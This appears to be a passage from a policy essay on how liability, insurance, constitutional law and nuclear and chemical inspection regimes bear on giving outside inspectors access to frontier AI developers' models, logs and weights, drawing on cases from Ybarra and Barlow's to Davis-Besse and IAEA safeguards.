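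In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to demand that a patient identify who had injured him when the defendants had put him to sleep for surgery. It quoted John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, which says it is just to make a defendant produce evidence because the main evidence is "practically accessible to him but inaccessible to the injured person". Everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the instruments that might have harmed him, therefore bore a "burden of initial explanation". The court also observed that the test had become the right to control rather than actual control. At a second trial, the judge found against every defendant, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

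An accident with an AI model could also involve several parties, including the developer, the cloud company that runs the computers, the firm that built a product on the model, and the user. A court that followed *Ybarra* could ask each of them for an explanation. It would not have to, because the judges limited their holding to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during treatment. An explanation in court is also closer to a report than to access, since the defendants first choose what to say and the plaintiff then has to find any gaps or errors.

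### Inspection after the harm

The judges in these cases inferred fault from the owner's sole control, demanded an explanation, or made the owner pay regardless of fault. None suggested that the injured person should have had a right to inspect beforehand. Byrne could not have demanded to see how the dealer stored his flour, and before the barrel fell, Byrne was just one of many people who used the street.

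Courts can sometimes act before any harm occurs. A neighbour can ask for an injunction ordering the tank owner to stop an activity or make a repair. But the neighbour generally has to show that serious harm is likely and imminent, and needs to see inside the tank to do so.

An injured person is in a better position once he has sued, because each side can then demand relevant evidence from the other in discovery. Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party ask to inspect documents and electronic data, test objects, and enter land to measure and sample it. An expert working for someone injured by an AI system could in principle examine logs, training records and even weights, which customers don't see.

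Even then, this access is limited. A judge can dismiss the claim before discovery if the allegations include too few facts, which is a danger for a plaintiff who knows little. The judge can also refuse demands out of proportion to the case and order the expert to keep trade secrets confidential. If the parties settle, the public may learn nothing.

Discovery also helps only if the evidence exists. The bottle in Escola was gone by the time of the trial. A developer that never tests for a danger has no worrying results to hand over, so the prospect of discovery may discourage it from testing. Strict liability reduces this effect, because the developer would have to pay damages whether or not its files showed carelessness.

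### When the harm exceeds the owner's assets

Inspection might be unnecessary if the threat of a lawsuit made owners careful enough. The legal economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

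Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into a formula. Let *x* be what an owner spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the owner minimises

*x + p(x) × h*

But an owner with assets *y*, whom victims would sue with probability *q*, minimises

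*x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)*

The two expressions match only if a suit is certain and the owner can pay in full. Otherwise the owner takes too little care.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $400 million a year would halve the risk, reducing expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so society would benefit if the owner bought it. But if the owner has only $20 billion to lose, the precaution would reduce its expected liability from $200 million a year to $100 million, a saving of much less than the $400 million it would spend.

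The result depends on the owner's wealth and on the chance of a suit:

| Owner's assets | Chance of a suit | Liability saved per year | Is the precaution worth $400 million to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| $80 billion | 100% | $400 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | 80% | $400 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |

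These figures assume strict liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because an owner who takes proper care escapes liability altogether. If a court would treat the $400 million precaution as proper care, buying it would cut the owner's expected liability from $200 million to nothing. The saving is still less than the cost, but the break-even point falls from $80 billion of assets to $40 billion. Unlike strict liability, however, a negligence rule requires the court to be able to tell, after the accident, whether the owner took the precaution.

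If a regulator required the precaution, the owner's limited assets would no longer matter. But Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell one owner's risk from another's and so has to set the same standard for all. The most dangerous owners then take too little precaution and the safest take too much. He finds that it usually works best to combine a modest standard for everyone with liability, which pushes the more dangerous owners to exceed that standard. If owners' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves.

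Shavell takes the regulator's ignorance as given, but inspection could reduce it. Suppose two owners each have a 1% yearly risk of an accident, which would cost $40 billion at one and $160 billion at the other. The $400 million precaution would reduce expected harm by $200 million a year at the first and $800 million at the second. If the regulator can't tell the owners apart, it does best to require the precaution of both, for a net gain of $200 million. If it can, it requires the precaution only of the more dangerous owner, and the net gain is $400 million. An inspection that distinguishes the two owners is therefore worth up to $200 million a year.

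### Insurers who send an inspector

An insurer could do the regulator's job if the owner buys insurance. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year, but $800 million of that would pay for losses the owner would never have to bear, so the owner would rather go without insurance. Shavell concludes that even cautious owners may decline insurance when their assets are small compared with the harm they could do.

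Suppose the law required the owner to buy insurance. An insurer that could confirm the precaution was in place would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the owner would gladly spend $400 million on the precaution. An insurer that could not confirm it would charge the same either way, so the owner would have no reason to take it. Shavell notes that insurers can check safety devices more easily than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Similarly, an AI company's insurer might easily confirm that monitoring software is running but struggle to judge how seriously staff take its alerts.

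Steam boilers in Victorian mills exploded often enough that a group in Manchester began organising regular inspections in 1854. Engineers from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers that the company insured. A mill owner who wanted cover had to agree by contract to let them in. He could keep them out by going without insurance.

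Boilers suited this system because they were fairly alike, they failed often enough for inspectors to learn what to look for, and an insurer could survive the loss from one explosion. AI catastrophes have no such record, and one might cost more than any insurer could pay. The US nuclear industry also faced potential losses too large to insure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain, even though the damage from an accident could exceed that amount.

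An insurer's incentive to inspect is limited by the most its policy could require it to pay. If that limit is $5 billion, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. The insurer's engineer also reports to the insurer, and the neighbors may never hear what he found.

### From barrels to models

Kierans and colleagues argue that ordinary negligence law already applies to frontier AI developers. American courts consider an industry's usual practice but can find it unreasonable. In 1932, a court found that running a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of proper care, even though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Voluntary AI standards could similarly serve as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

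The tugboat case also suggests how negligence law might come close to creating a duty of access. Suppose an outside audit costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of the $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.9%. The audit would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year, so a court could hold that a developer acted unreasonably by going without one, even if no other developer had one. But the court would rule only after an accident, and the victims would probably have to show that an audit would have caught the fault.

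Res ipsa loquitur's control requirement is easier to meet for a closed model than it was for the bottle in *Escola*. The plaintiff there had to account for the bottle after it left the bottler, but a closed model never leaves the developer's service. Users do supply the prompts, so a plaintiff would still have to rule out misuse. The doctrine also requires that such accidents seldom happen without negligence, which is harder to show the less the technology is understood. The court in *Escola* could rely on a nearly infallible test for bottles. Nobody has a test like that for frontier models, so a developer could plausibly say that its model failed despite every reasonable precaution.

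*MacPherson* and *Escola* also concern goods on the market. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. Such a system has no outside customers, so it is more like the reservoir in *Rylands*, a hazard that its owner keeps for its own purposes. But *Rylands* is a rule about land that courts have narrowed, and a judge would have to extend it a long way to cover software. The paper finds a closer model in nuclear law, under which an operator with poor security remains liable for harm that third parties cause. By analogy, a developer with poor security would be liable for what thieves did with its weights.

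Even so, there is a good case that liability makes a duty of access unnecessary. Liability leaves decisions about care to the developer, which knows its model better than any outside inspector will. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what happened inside the company, and compulsory insurance could cover some of the damages the developer couldn't pay. Keeping auditors out also removes the risk that they will leak the model's weights.

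The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed dealing with the problem of limited assets by having courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to being catastrophes. In the earlier example of the owner with $20 billion, the same carelessness might also create a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident, and the $400 million precaution would halve that chance. Ordinary compensation for the smaller accident would raise the owner's total saving from the precaution from $100 million to only $150 million. If the court added $5 billion in punitive damages for each such accident, the saving would reach $400 million and the precaution would pay for itself. The owner could afford these damages, and courts could impose them without waiting for a catastrophe.

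The weak point is that someone has to notice the smaller accident and trace it to the developer. Shavell warns that victims may not sue when harm is widely spread or its source is hard to identify. If a criminal used a model to help make a pathogen, the best evidence might be in the developer's own logs. Near misses inside the company would be even harder for outsiders to discover. Inspection would still be necessary under insurance, because an insurer can't reward precautions it can't check, but insurance would change who sends the inspector and who reads the findings.

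Liability also gives the people at risk some grounds for confidence in advance, since a company that could lose everything has a reason to be careful. How much confidence is justified depends on the amounts of money involved. In the original example, with no punitive damages and no compulsory insurance, a neighbour who knew all the figures would correctly predict that the owner would not take the precaution.

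## When an owner may lawfully refuse an inspector

To fill the gaps that liability and insurance leave, a legislature could order owners to admit inspectors. In the United States, an owner could challenge that order under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government, and the Fifth, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The villagers beside the tank have no such order, so an engineer they sent in without the owner's permission would be trespassing.

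### Mr Barlow asks for a warrant

On September 11, 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the work areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, asked for a search warrant and turned the inspector away when he could not produce one. Barlow refused again after a court ordered him to let the inspector in.

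In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the business owner, Barlow, by five votes to three. The statute let inspectors enter any workplace at reasonable times. Justice Byron White wrote that this gave officials in the field "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. If inspectors needed a warrant, a neutral officer would review that choice first, and the owner would learn what the inspector was allowed to examine. The Court had already exempted inspections of liquor and gun dealers from the warrant requirement, reasoning that people who enter a trade with a long history of close supervision in effect consent to it. White refused to extend that reasoning to every employer.

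The warrant requirement that Barlow won gives owners only limited protection. An inspector can get a warrant without evidence that the owner has broken a rule, by showing that the business was chosen under a general plan based on neutral facts, such as how many people work in each industry in an area. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, would have allowed routine inspections without any warrant. He also objected that the Constitution doesn't permit warrants without probable cause, meaning good reason to suspect a violation.

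### Mines and junkyards

Three years later, the Court allowed federal inspectors to enter mines without a warrant. The case began when an inspector visited quarries owned by the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to see whether it had corrected 25 violations found in an earlier inspection. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let him continue without a warrant.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against a quarry company that had turned away a mine inspector who had no warrant. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the law protects business owners only from unreasonable inspections. He cited mining's notorious accident record and found that the mine safety statute limited inspectors much as a warrant would. The statute required at least four inspections a year of each underground mine and two of each surface mine, and operators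 could read in advance the standards they had to meet. If an operator refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in. The government had to ask a court for an order, and the operator could ask the same court to protect its trade secrets.

Dewey's side argued that quarry owners could hardly have accepted inspection by entering the trade, since federal inspectors had been visiting quarries only since 1966. Marshall answered that if only long-standing regulation counted, the government could never inspect new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. Justice Potter Stewart, the lone dissenter, thought this misread the Fourth Amendment because it let Congress call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily, and then use that regulation to justify searching it without a warrant.

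The next case had little to do with safety. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the cars and parts he held. He had neither. They checked some identification numbers against a police computer and found that he had stolen vehicles. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld the search by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

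1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed a warrant.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant: it tells owners that inspections will happen and what they will cover, and it limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Blackmun counted junkyards as closely regulated because their owners needed a licence, had to keep records and faced criminal penalties. New York had added the inspection rule only in 1979, but he noted that the city had regulated junk shops for at least 140 years. New York's courts later rejected the exception under the state constitution, in *People v. Scott* (1992). A state that wants to inspect AI developers may therefore have to satisfy its own constitution as well as the federal one.

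### The hotel register

Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Motel owners sued, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that hotel owners must have a chance to take an officer's demand for the register to a neutral decision-maker before they face any penalty for refusing. She called this "precompliance review", and it need not be elaborate. An officer could fill in an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without evidence of wrongdoing. A hotel that objected could ask an administrative judge to cancel it. If the officer had reason to think that someone would tamper with the register, he could guard it until the hearing.

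The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Unlike those businesses, she wrote, running a hotel poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Rules that apply to most businesses, such as a duty to hold a licence or collect taxes, could not make hotels closely regulated, because then almost any business would qualify. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required for most government inspection programs* describes the decision as a significant restriction of the earlier exception.

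### When a right of entry takes property

California let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers. In October 2015, organisers entered a nursery without giving the required written notice, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*. The nursery argued that the state had taken its property without paying, and in 2021 the Supreme Court agreed 6–3.

The organisers could enter for three hours a day on 120 days a year. Chief Justice John Roberts held that this took away the owner's right to exclude others, which SCOTUSblog reports he considered one of the most important rights of ownership. A court usually decides whether a regulation has taken property by weighing several factors, including the owner's financial loss. Under *Cedar Point*, a regulation that forces an owner to let people onto the property is a taking without any such weighing, even if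 the visitors do no damage.

Read broadly, the ruling could have ended most inspection of businesses, or at least made it expensive. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* sets out three limits that Roberts used to avoid that result. First, an isolated trespass is not a taking. Second, an entry that property law has always allowed is not a taking either, and Roberts included reasonable searches by officials in this category. Third, the government can make access a condition of a benefit such as a permit, if the condition has an "essential nexus" to the permit rule's purpose and is in "rough proportionality" to it. For example, a city could require a restaurant to admit a hygiene inspector in return for its licence, but it would struggle to justify requiring it to admit a film crew.

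Roberts expected health and safety inspections, including those of pesticides and nuclear material, to pass this test easily. Justice Stephen Breyer was less sure, and his dissent listed inspection rules that the decision might endanger, from food inspection to preschool licensing, as Lewis & Clark Law School notes. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) called the effect on environmental and public health programmes unclear.

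### Secrets handed to a regulator

An owner can also lose trade secrets through an inspection, even if the inspector removes nothing from the building. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before selling a pesticide. It sued after Congress, in 1978, let the agency use one company's data when considering a rival's application and publish some of the data.

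Blackmun, writing for the Court, held that trade secrets are property and that the government can take them by disclosing them. Whether a disclosure was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so publishing them could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew that the agency might share them and submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell. Seven of the eight participating justices joined the whole opinion, and Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on data from before 1972. The Court also refused to block the programme, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

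The *Monsanto* ruling makes it fairly clear that a legislature can require disclosure if it announces the terms first and then keeps to them. But the government can't treat every sale as a benefit that it grants. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit like Monsanto's permission to sell pesticides. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the two because raisins are a healthy snack and not a dangerous pesticide.

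These cases concern secrets that a regulator publishes or lets a rival use. A trade secret loses its legal protection when its owner reveals it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, so an inspector who is bound to secrecy can see it without ending that protection. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Imposing a similar duty on a private auditor would usually require a contract or a new statute.

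### If an AI developer refused

Suppose Congress ordered the developers of closed frontier models to let federal inspectors examine their weights, logs and internal test results, and one developer refused. The inspectors could still get some of what they want. White wrote in *Barlow's* that an inspector without a warrant may observe whatever the public can, and that employees may report violations they see. Officials could presumably prompt the model like any other customer, and the Fourth Amendment would not stop an engineer from telling them about a disabled monitor. But the appeals court in *Patel* treated a hotel's records as private property that the hotel could keep others from reading, and the same reasoning should cover a developer's files, including its weights and logs.

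The developer would then argue that its business is not closely regulated. No court has decided this question for frontier AI, but today the developer would probably be right, because the list of closely regulated industries is short (liquor, guns, mines and junkyards) and few rules apply only to frontier developers. If Congress added licences, detailed safety standards and scheduled inspections, the government could cite Marshall's remark about nuclear power to argue that a new industry can qualify. It could also point to the danger, since it would be hard to argue that a model with Astra's "Critical" rating is no more dangerous than a hotel.

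Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to meet *Burger*'s three conditions. Preventing catastrophic accidents is clearly a substantial interest, which satisfies the first. The second, that inspecting without a warrant is necessary, is harder to show. If a developer has to preserve a model's weights, inspectors testing them for dangerous abilities lose little by waiting for a hearing. A surprise visit is easier to justify when inspectors are checking that monitoring software is always running, because a developer given notice could switch the software on before they arrived. But Sotomayor rejected a similar argument about hotels doctoring their registers, partly because police can obtain a warrant without notifying the owner. The third condition depends on how the statute is drafted. A statute that allowed inspection "whenever necessary" would probably fail, whereas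 one that required two inspections of each frontier model a year, against published standards, would have a good chance of being upheld.

Congress could avoid most of this trouble by replacing warrantless inspection with subpoenas for records and warrants for entry, and by letting a judge hear objections before any penalty applied. Under the reasoning in *Patel*, such a law should be valid even if frontier AI is not closely regulated. The Fourth Amendment would then give the developer a hearing and some control over the scope of the inspection, but would not let it block the inspection. The developer could ask the judge to keep inspectors from copying the weights, much as courts have ordered mine inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. Scope would matter a great deal, because White warned in *Barlow's* that a search of documents needs especially careful limits, and a frontier developer's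 logs may include millions of private conversations with customers.

For the takings argument, the developer would want to show that it received no benefit in return for access. US federal law requires no general licence to train or sell a frontier model, so Congress currently has no obvious permit to which it could attach an inspection, though it could create one. The developer would then cite the raisin case and argue that selling software is an ordinary use of its own property. The government would answer that a model that can help attack well-defended computer systems is closer to a pesticide than to raisins. The government could also make access a condition of a narrower permission, such as an export licence or a government contract, but the inspection would have to relate to the purpose of that permission.

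Even an owner who holds a licence might be able to refuse an inspector. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a federal appeals court revived a claim that a state had unlawfully made people give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence. The court also doubted that their industry was closely regulated, because it had no long tradition of regulation.

Both amendments restrict only the government, so neither applies when a developer invites in an auditor from a private firm. If a law compelled the developer to admit the auditor, however, the AI audit would probably count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. A developer that could choose its own auditor would have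 a weaker objection.

*Cedar Point* is a bigger obstacle for private auditors than for officials, because the union organisers were also private visitors and Roberts's allowance for reasonable searches concerned officials. A law on private audits would therefore be safest if it made the audit a condition of a licence. *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* argues that even the organisers' access should have passed the test for such conditions, since it helped end violent labour disputes and produce agreements that protected workers from pesticides. The Court did not accept that connection, but an AI audit is much more directly connected to public safety.

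An auditor might also examine the model over a secure connection from her own office, without entering the developer's property. To rely on *Cedar Point*, the developer would then have to argue that remote access to its computers is a physical entry. No court has decided whether *Cedar Point* covers this kind of AI audit. If it does not, a judge would probably apply the older test, which weighs the developer's losses and expectations. The developer would have few losses to show if the audit kept its secrets confidential.

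Congress can also give a private auditor only limited power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, because a federal agency kept the final decision. By that reasoning, a private auditor could report that a model was unsafe, but a government official should decide whether to order it off the market.

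If a court did find a taking, it would usually order the government to pay compensation. The amount might be small for an auditor's visit to an office, but it could be billions of dollars if the weights leaked, which gives the government a strong financial reason to accept strict secrecy rules.

### Judges before or after the visit

European law also protects business premises, though often later in the process. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for one's home and private life can cover a lawyer's office, but accepted that states may have more freedom to search businesses than homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it ruled against France because officials had searched road-building companies' offices without a judge's permission and with too few other safeguards.

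The European Union's competition inspectors, however, can act on a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that refuses to submit risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The EU's highest court accepted this system in *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), because a company can challenge the inspection in court afterwards. National law may still require a judge's approval before the police help inspectors to enter. Under similar rules, an AI developer might therefore be able to insist on a hearing before handing over its files in San Francisco, but in Brussels it might have to hand them over before it could challenge the inspection in court.

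## How nuclear and chemical sites are inspected without giving up their secrets

Bill Barlow could turn away an inspector who had no warrant, but the owner of an American nuclear power plant has to give the inspector an office. International inspectors of nuclear material and chemical factories have narrower rights, which governments negotiated clause by clause. In each case, inspectors need to see enough to answer their question without taking the owner's secrets with them. Auditors of a closed AI model face the same difficulty.

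### An office inside the plant

In the United States, section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who holds or seeks a reactor licence to let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, inspect the related records, premises, activities and nuclear material. The plant must also provide a rent-free office where staff cannot see or overhear the inspector. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", but they must show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. At a power reactor, staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

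According to an NRC paper, people who commented on a draft of the rule suggested the comparison with employees. The comparison makes obstruction easy to recognise, because an inspector can ask whether an ordinary engineer would have been let through the same door. Visiting inspectors have slightly weaker rights, because an NRC legal opinion lets plants require them to have an escort in vital, radiation and contamination areas.

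Resident inspection began as a trial in 1974, when two inspectors covered four reactor sites, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. The NRC made the programme permanent in 1977 and expanded it faster after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

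Each US nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They read operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and hear employees' safety concerns. Since they usually live nearby, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff and reassigns them after at most seven years. Their findings go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, but a company can ask the agency to withhold trade secrets, so inspectors see much more than the public does. If a company refused them entry, the NRC could fine it or suspend its licence.

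### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked metal tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through the more than six inches of steel that should have held it upright, leaving a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was left to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was not designed for this, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

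If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed too, the reactor core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years at a plant with resident inspectors, and it had left several signs:

- The reactor had normally lost at most 0.06 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks. The rate rose to as much as 0.8 gallons in 1998, mainly because of a faulty valve, and stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 after the company repaired the valve. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon.
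- Boric acid, which the cooling water contains to help control the reaction, kept settling on the building's air coolers. Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before.
- Filters on the radiation monitors, which used to last a month, sometimes clogged within a day. In 1999 they began collecting rust.
- When the plant shut down to refuel in April 2000, staff reported about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits that had leaked from openings around the lid.

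NRC inspectors knew about the leak, the coolers and the filters. The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the senior resident inspector also knew in 2000 that there was acid on the lid, but neither followed it up nor told his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, which would have been less alarming than red ones. A company official told GAO that he had shown one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rust-coloured deposits. That inspector didn't remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant.

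None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had training in this kind of corrosion. Tests had shown that leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew of the results.

The agency was also paying more attention to other plants. It regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and spent 1,422 inspection hours there in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. For about a year the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. In 2001 a visiting team checked how the company handled its own problem reports, choosing which ones to read from a list of short summaries. The summary for the lid mentioned acid but not its colour or quantity, and the team did not select that report.

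The owner, FirstEnergy, made things worse. In 2000 its staff stopped cleaning the lid before finishing, partly to keep to schedule. Its quality auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning" without having looked at the lid.

In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its Davis-Besse plant's next refuelling in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. According to the NRC task force, FirstEnergy's account of earlier inspections did not match the company's own records and videotapes. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements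 Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report gave an unbalanced picture of the NRC's actions. But the NRC's own task force had already concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to connect the information it had.

Better access would probably not have helped much, because the inspectors could already go wherever employees went. They lacked the training to recognise what they saw and the time to pursue it. The hole was found because the NRC had learned of cracks at another plant and could press Davis-Besse to look for the same fault. The value of a duty to admit "qualified" outsiders therefore depends heavily on how qualified they are.

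The case does not show that resident inspectors are useless, since a leak they catch early never becomes widely known. An unnamed NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, including "significant safety findings". This is weak evidence from someone with a stake in the programme, but it is plausible.

The right to enter also leaves open how often inspectors visit. In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that help cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing the industry's improved performance. It kept two resident inspectors at each plant, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Team inspections of how plants handle their own problem reports will come every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. These inspections succeeded the one that passed over the lid in 2001, and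 their procedure has produced more findings than any other, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray questioned whether the agency had adequately assessed how its many reforms together affect safety.

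### Weighing plutonium

Governments don't operate under a licence that a regulator can revoke, so inspectors need a government's agreement to check its nuclear programme. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to pursue disarmament talks.

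These checks, known as safeguards, follow a model agreement from the early 1970s. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility. The two sides then agree on "strategic points", places where measurements should together be enough to account for all the declared material. On a routine visit, inspectors may go to those points and read the accounts, but have no general right to wander around the site. They weigh and sample the material, install cameras, and put seals on containers. For each area they calculate:

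*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)*

The amount of plutonium measured at a plant rarely matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the error is 8 kilograms. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

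IAEA inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may make some routine visits unannounced. The state has to accept each inspector by name and can later withdraw its consent, as Iran did in September 2023 for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The agency protested, but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

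To protect commercial secrets, a state can have inspectors study sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copies leave the country. It can also ask for a boundary around a secret step in a process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without watching what happens inside. This works because any plutonium that went in and has not come out must still be there.

If a state refuses access, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. In 1993 North Korea refused to open two sites where the agency expected to find waste from undeclared plutonium production. It announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the board reported it. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The refusal had given other governments a clear warning, but the IAEA had no power to force North Korea to open the sites.

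### Iraq's undeclared buildings

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. They had checked the declared material at the agreed points while the secret work went on in other buildings.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors already on a site can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, while elsewhere they normally give 24 hours. They can also collect dust from surfaces, since a few particles may reveal that someone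 has enriched uranium nearby. A state that does not reject a new inspector within three months is considered to have accepted them.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol provides for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed rules that protect secrets. A state can ask for such rules to protect commercial information, or knowledge that would help someone else build a bomb. But the rules may not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that the state isn't hiding nuclear material or activities. States can decline the protocol, and Brazil and Egypt have long done so.

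### Shrouds, samples and a choice of buildings

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover thousands of ordinary factories because some of the chemicals they handle can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A chemical company may have spent years perfecting a process that a trained inspector could understand in an afternoon.

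Member states declare their relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules according to their danger and their civilian uses, and inspectors' rights vary accordingly:

| Site | Minimum notice | Longest stay unless both sides agree to more |
|---|---|---|
| Plant with Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol | 48 hours before reaching the plant | 96 hours |
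| Plant with Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk | 120 hours before reaching the plant | 24 hours |
| Other declared organic chemical plant | 120 hours before reaching the plant | 24 hours |
| Any place, declared or not, after a challenge by another member | 12 hours before reaching the country | 84 hours |

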